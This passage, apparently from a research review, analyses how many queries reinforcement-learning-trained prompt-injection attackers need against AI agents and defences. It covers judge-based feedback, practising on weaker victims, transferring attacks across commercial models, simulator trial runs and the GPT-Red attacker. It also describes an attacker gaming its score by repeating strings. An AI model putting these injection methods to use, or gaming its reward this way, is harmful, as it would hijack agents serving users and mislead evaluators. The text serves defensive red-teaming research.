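With $K = 8$ and a 20 per cent success rate, 83 per cent of groups are informative, and the attacker needs about 10 queries to get each informative group. At a 0.1 per cent success rate, fewer than 1 per cent of groups are informative, and each takes about 1,000 queries. An attacker with that success rate and a budget of 260 queries has a 77 per cent chance of using them all before its first success. *Climbing the Hill* reports that this problem prevents PISmith, another recent attacker trained by reinforcement learning, from learning effectively against the strongest commercial models.

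Nasr and colleagues observed the same long wait against Data Sentinel, a defence that uses a secret key to detect injections. The attacker's scores stayed uniformly low until it found a few texts that partly worked, then improved quickly. Partial success could raise the score because the score was based on the probabilities that the victim gave to the desired words. An outsider can use such scores only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

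Chen and colleagues get graded scores without them by using a second language model, which compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. In a controlled test, they removed the training, this feedback or both, and measured success on the 144 banking combinations.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback | 97.7% | 36.6% |
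| Training without feedback | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Feedback without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-5-nano, feedback raises the success rate by 2 points without training and by nearly 12 with it, so it seems to help mainly by giving the attacker something to learn from. Sampling error is roughly 4 points for each of the higher figures, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Feedback makes almost no difference against GPT-4.1-nano, against which attacks often succeed. The test compares success rates under the same query limit, so it doesn't measure how many queries feedback saves.

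### The price of a judge

Feedback also costs money, because the algorithm Chen and colleagues published calls the second model once for every text, or up to 260 times. When they discuss running time, however, they describe only one call per group of eight texts. In either case, the second model judges the texts without running the victim, and a short comparison should take far less computation than a full run of an agent.

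The larger risk is a wrong score. While every attempt fails, the comparison may be the only part of the reward that varies. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a tiny difference then produces a full-sized update. Two failed texts with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 get advantages of 1 and −1, just as a success and a failure would. Giving the judge a lower weight in the reward wouldn't help, because the division cancels the weight.

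False successes also matter more when real ones are rare. Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of failures as successes. In 10,000 attempts, the judge rewards about 10 real successes and 100 failures, so more than 90 per cent of the rewards train the attacker to fool the judge.

Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker exploit its score in this way. It learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which makes a model likely to repeat the string too, but this revealed little about the defence. They checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such cases. AgentDojo avoids much of the problem by checking the agent's actions with a program, but identifying harmful answers usually requires a judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives its judge a separate scoring guide for each goal. Wallace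 and colleagues reject requests that only ask the victim to translate harmful text the attacker has supplied.

### Practising on an easier victim

RL-Hammer deals with rare successes by training the attacker against a weak, undefended victim and a strong one at the same time. If the attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time against the weak victim, most groups contain a success to learn from. However, running both victims on every text doubles $n_v$, and what the attacker learns from the weak victim helps against the strong one only if the two fail in related ways.

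*PISmith* (2026) criticises this approach for the extra cost, and found that RL-Hammer still did less well than it could have on difficult benchmarks. This evidence comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and it doesn't show how many queries using the weak victim saves.

Wallace and colleagues let the difficulty rise by training the victims along with the attacker. In controlled experiments, victims trained this way became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than victims that faced an attacker with frozen weights. Later checkpoints of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the victim. Wallace and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that attackers trained against one unchanging victim did better against that victim but worse against others.

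### Reusing an attack on another model

An attacker can avoid most queries to an expensive victim by training against a cheaper one. Chen and colleagues trained attacks on GPT-5-nano, tested them on four other commercial models, and compared them with RL-Hammer. One test used a single goal with 16 banking tasks, and the other used eight combinations from across the benchmark.

| New victim | Chen and colleagues' method (banking) | RL-Hammer (banking) | Chen and colleagues' method (mixed) | RL-Hammer (mixed) |
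|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |

The change from 1.7 to 55.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how strongly the result depends on the tasks. GPT-5-nano is also a closed model, so the test doesn't show how well an attack trained against an open model, which anyone can run without paying per query, would work against a closed one.

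Chen and colleagues emphasise that their texts took at most 260 queries each, against 3,900 for RL-Hammer. But they chose the five most successful training cases as their sources, and finding those cases by attacking all 144 banking combinations could take 37,440 queries. If RL-Hammer was limited to 3,900 queries in total, it made only 4 per cent as many attempts as in *Heads of Security* and may have needed more training.

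Reuse seems to work best against weak victims. One of Chen and colleagues' texts, which reads like nonsense, succeeded unchanged in 70 of the 949 combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only two with GPT-5-nano. Researchers testing a new defence therefore often train new attackers. *SecOPD* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each defence it evaluates and gives each attacker ten attempts at every test case.

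### Trial runs and the victim's reasoning

A developer can let the attacker test drafts on a copy of the victim. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the company's browser agent. Before submitting an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the victim and returns the victim's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, several times over. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed, some of which steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The post gives no query counts, computing costs or comparison with an attacker that lacks the simulator.

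Wallace and colleagues later made part of that comparison. They tested an attacker with frozen weights on independent attempts and on sequential attempts, where it had the results of earlier ones, with the same number of victim queries for each. The attacker succeeded more often with sequential attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

In one example, an attacker learned to find a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing down the possibilities. Guessing one number at a time takes about 5,000 queries on average, but 14 are enough if each reply rules out half of the remaining numbers.

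Testing drafts on the victim model before submitting one uses extra queries, as look-ahead does in Go. An attacker that tests ten drafts before each submission makes eleven queries per attempt, so it reduces the total number of training queries only if it needs less than an eleventh as many attempts as an attacker that doesn't test drafts.

OpenAI also expects attackers to do better if they can read the victim's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. This would fit the small GPT-2 experiment, in which attackers that read the victim's activations took an early lead. But neither of OpenAI's accounts compares attackers with and without access to the reasoning. In the closest measurement, Nasr's search succeeded against MELON on one model in 76 per cent of cases without information about how the defence worked, and in 95 per cent with it.

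### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker that finds one successful trick may keep repeating it, so a developer learns little from further queries. In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single victim often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They got better results by training against many victims that resisted different attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen victims, some of the attacks that worked on one victim failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each.

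Nasr's search encourages variety by keeping the best text in each of several categories based on length and diversity. This worked better than a single pool in a few settings, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. Neither study measures how many queries variety saves.

### An attacker as expensive as a product

The largest of these attackers is GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained starting from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used about as much computation as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, but don't give a figure in GPU-hours. The total would be far larger if it included the training of GPT-5.5 itself, which OpenAI had already paid for.

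GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of victim queries. On ten data-theft tasks, the two made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. The extra training therefore seems to help mainly on hard tasks, as it did for Chen and colleagues' much smaller attacker.

OpenAI can spread the cost of training GPT-Red over many tests and use its attacks to train new models. It trained GPT-5.6 on some of these attacks, and in one test GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4 per cent of the time. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, repaired victims also beat the latest attacker easily until researchers trained the attacker against them. Training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 would show how much the repair had raised the cost of a successful attack.
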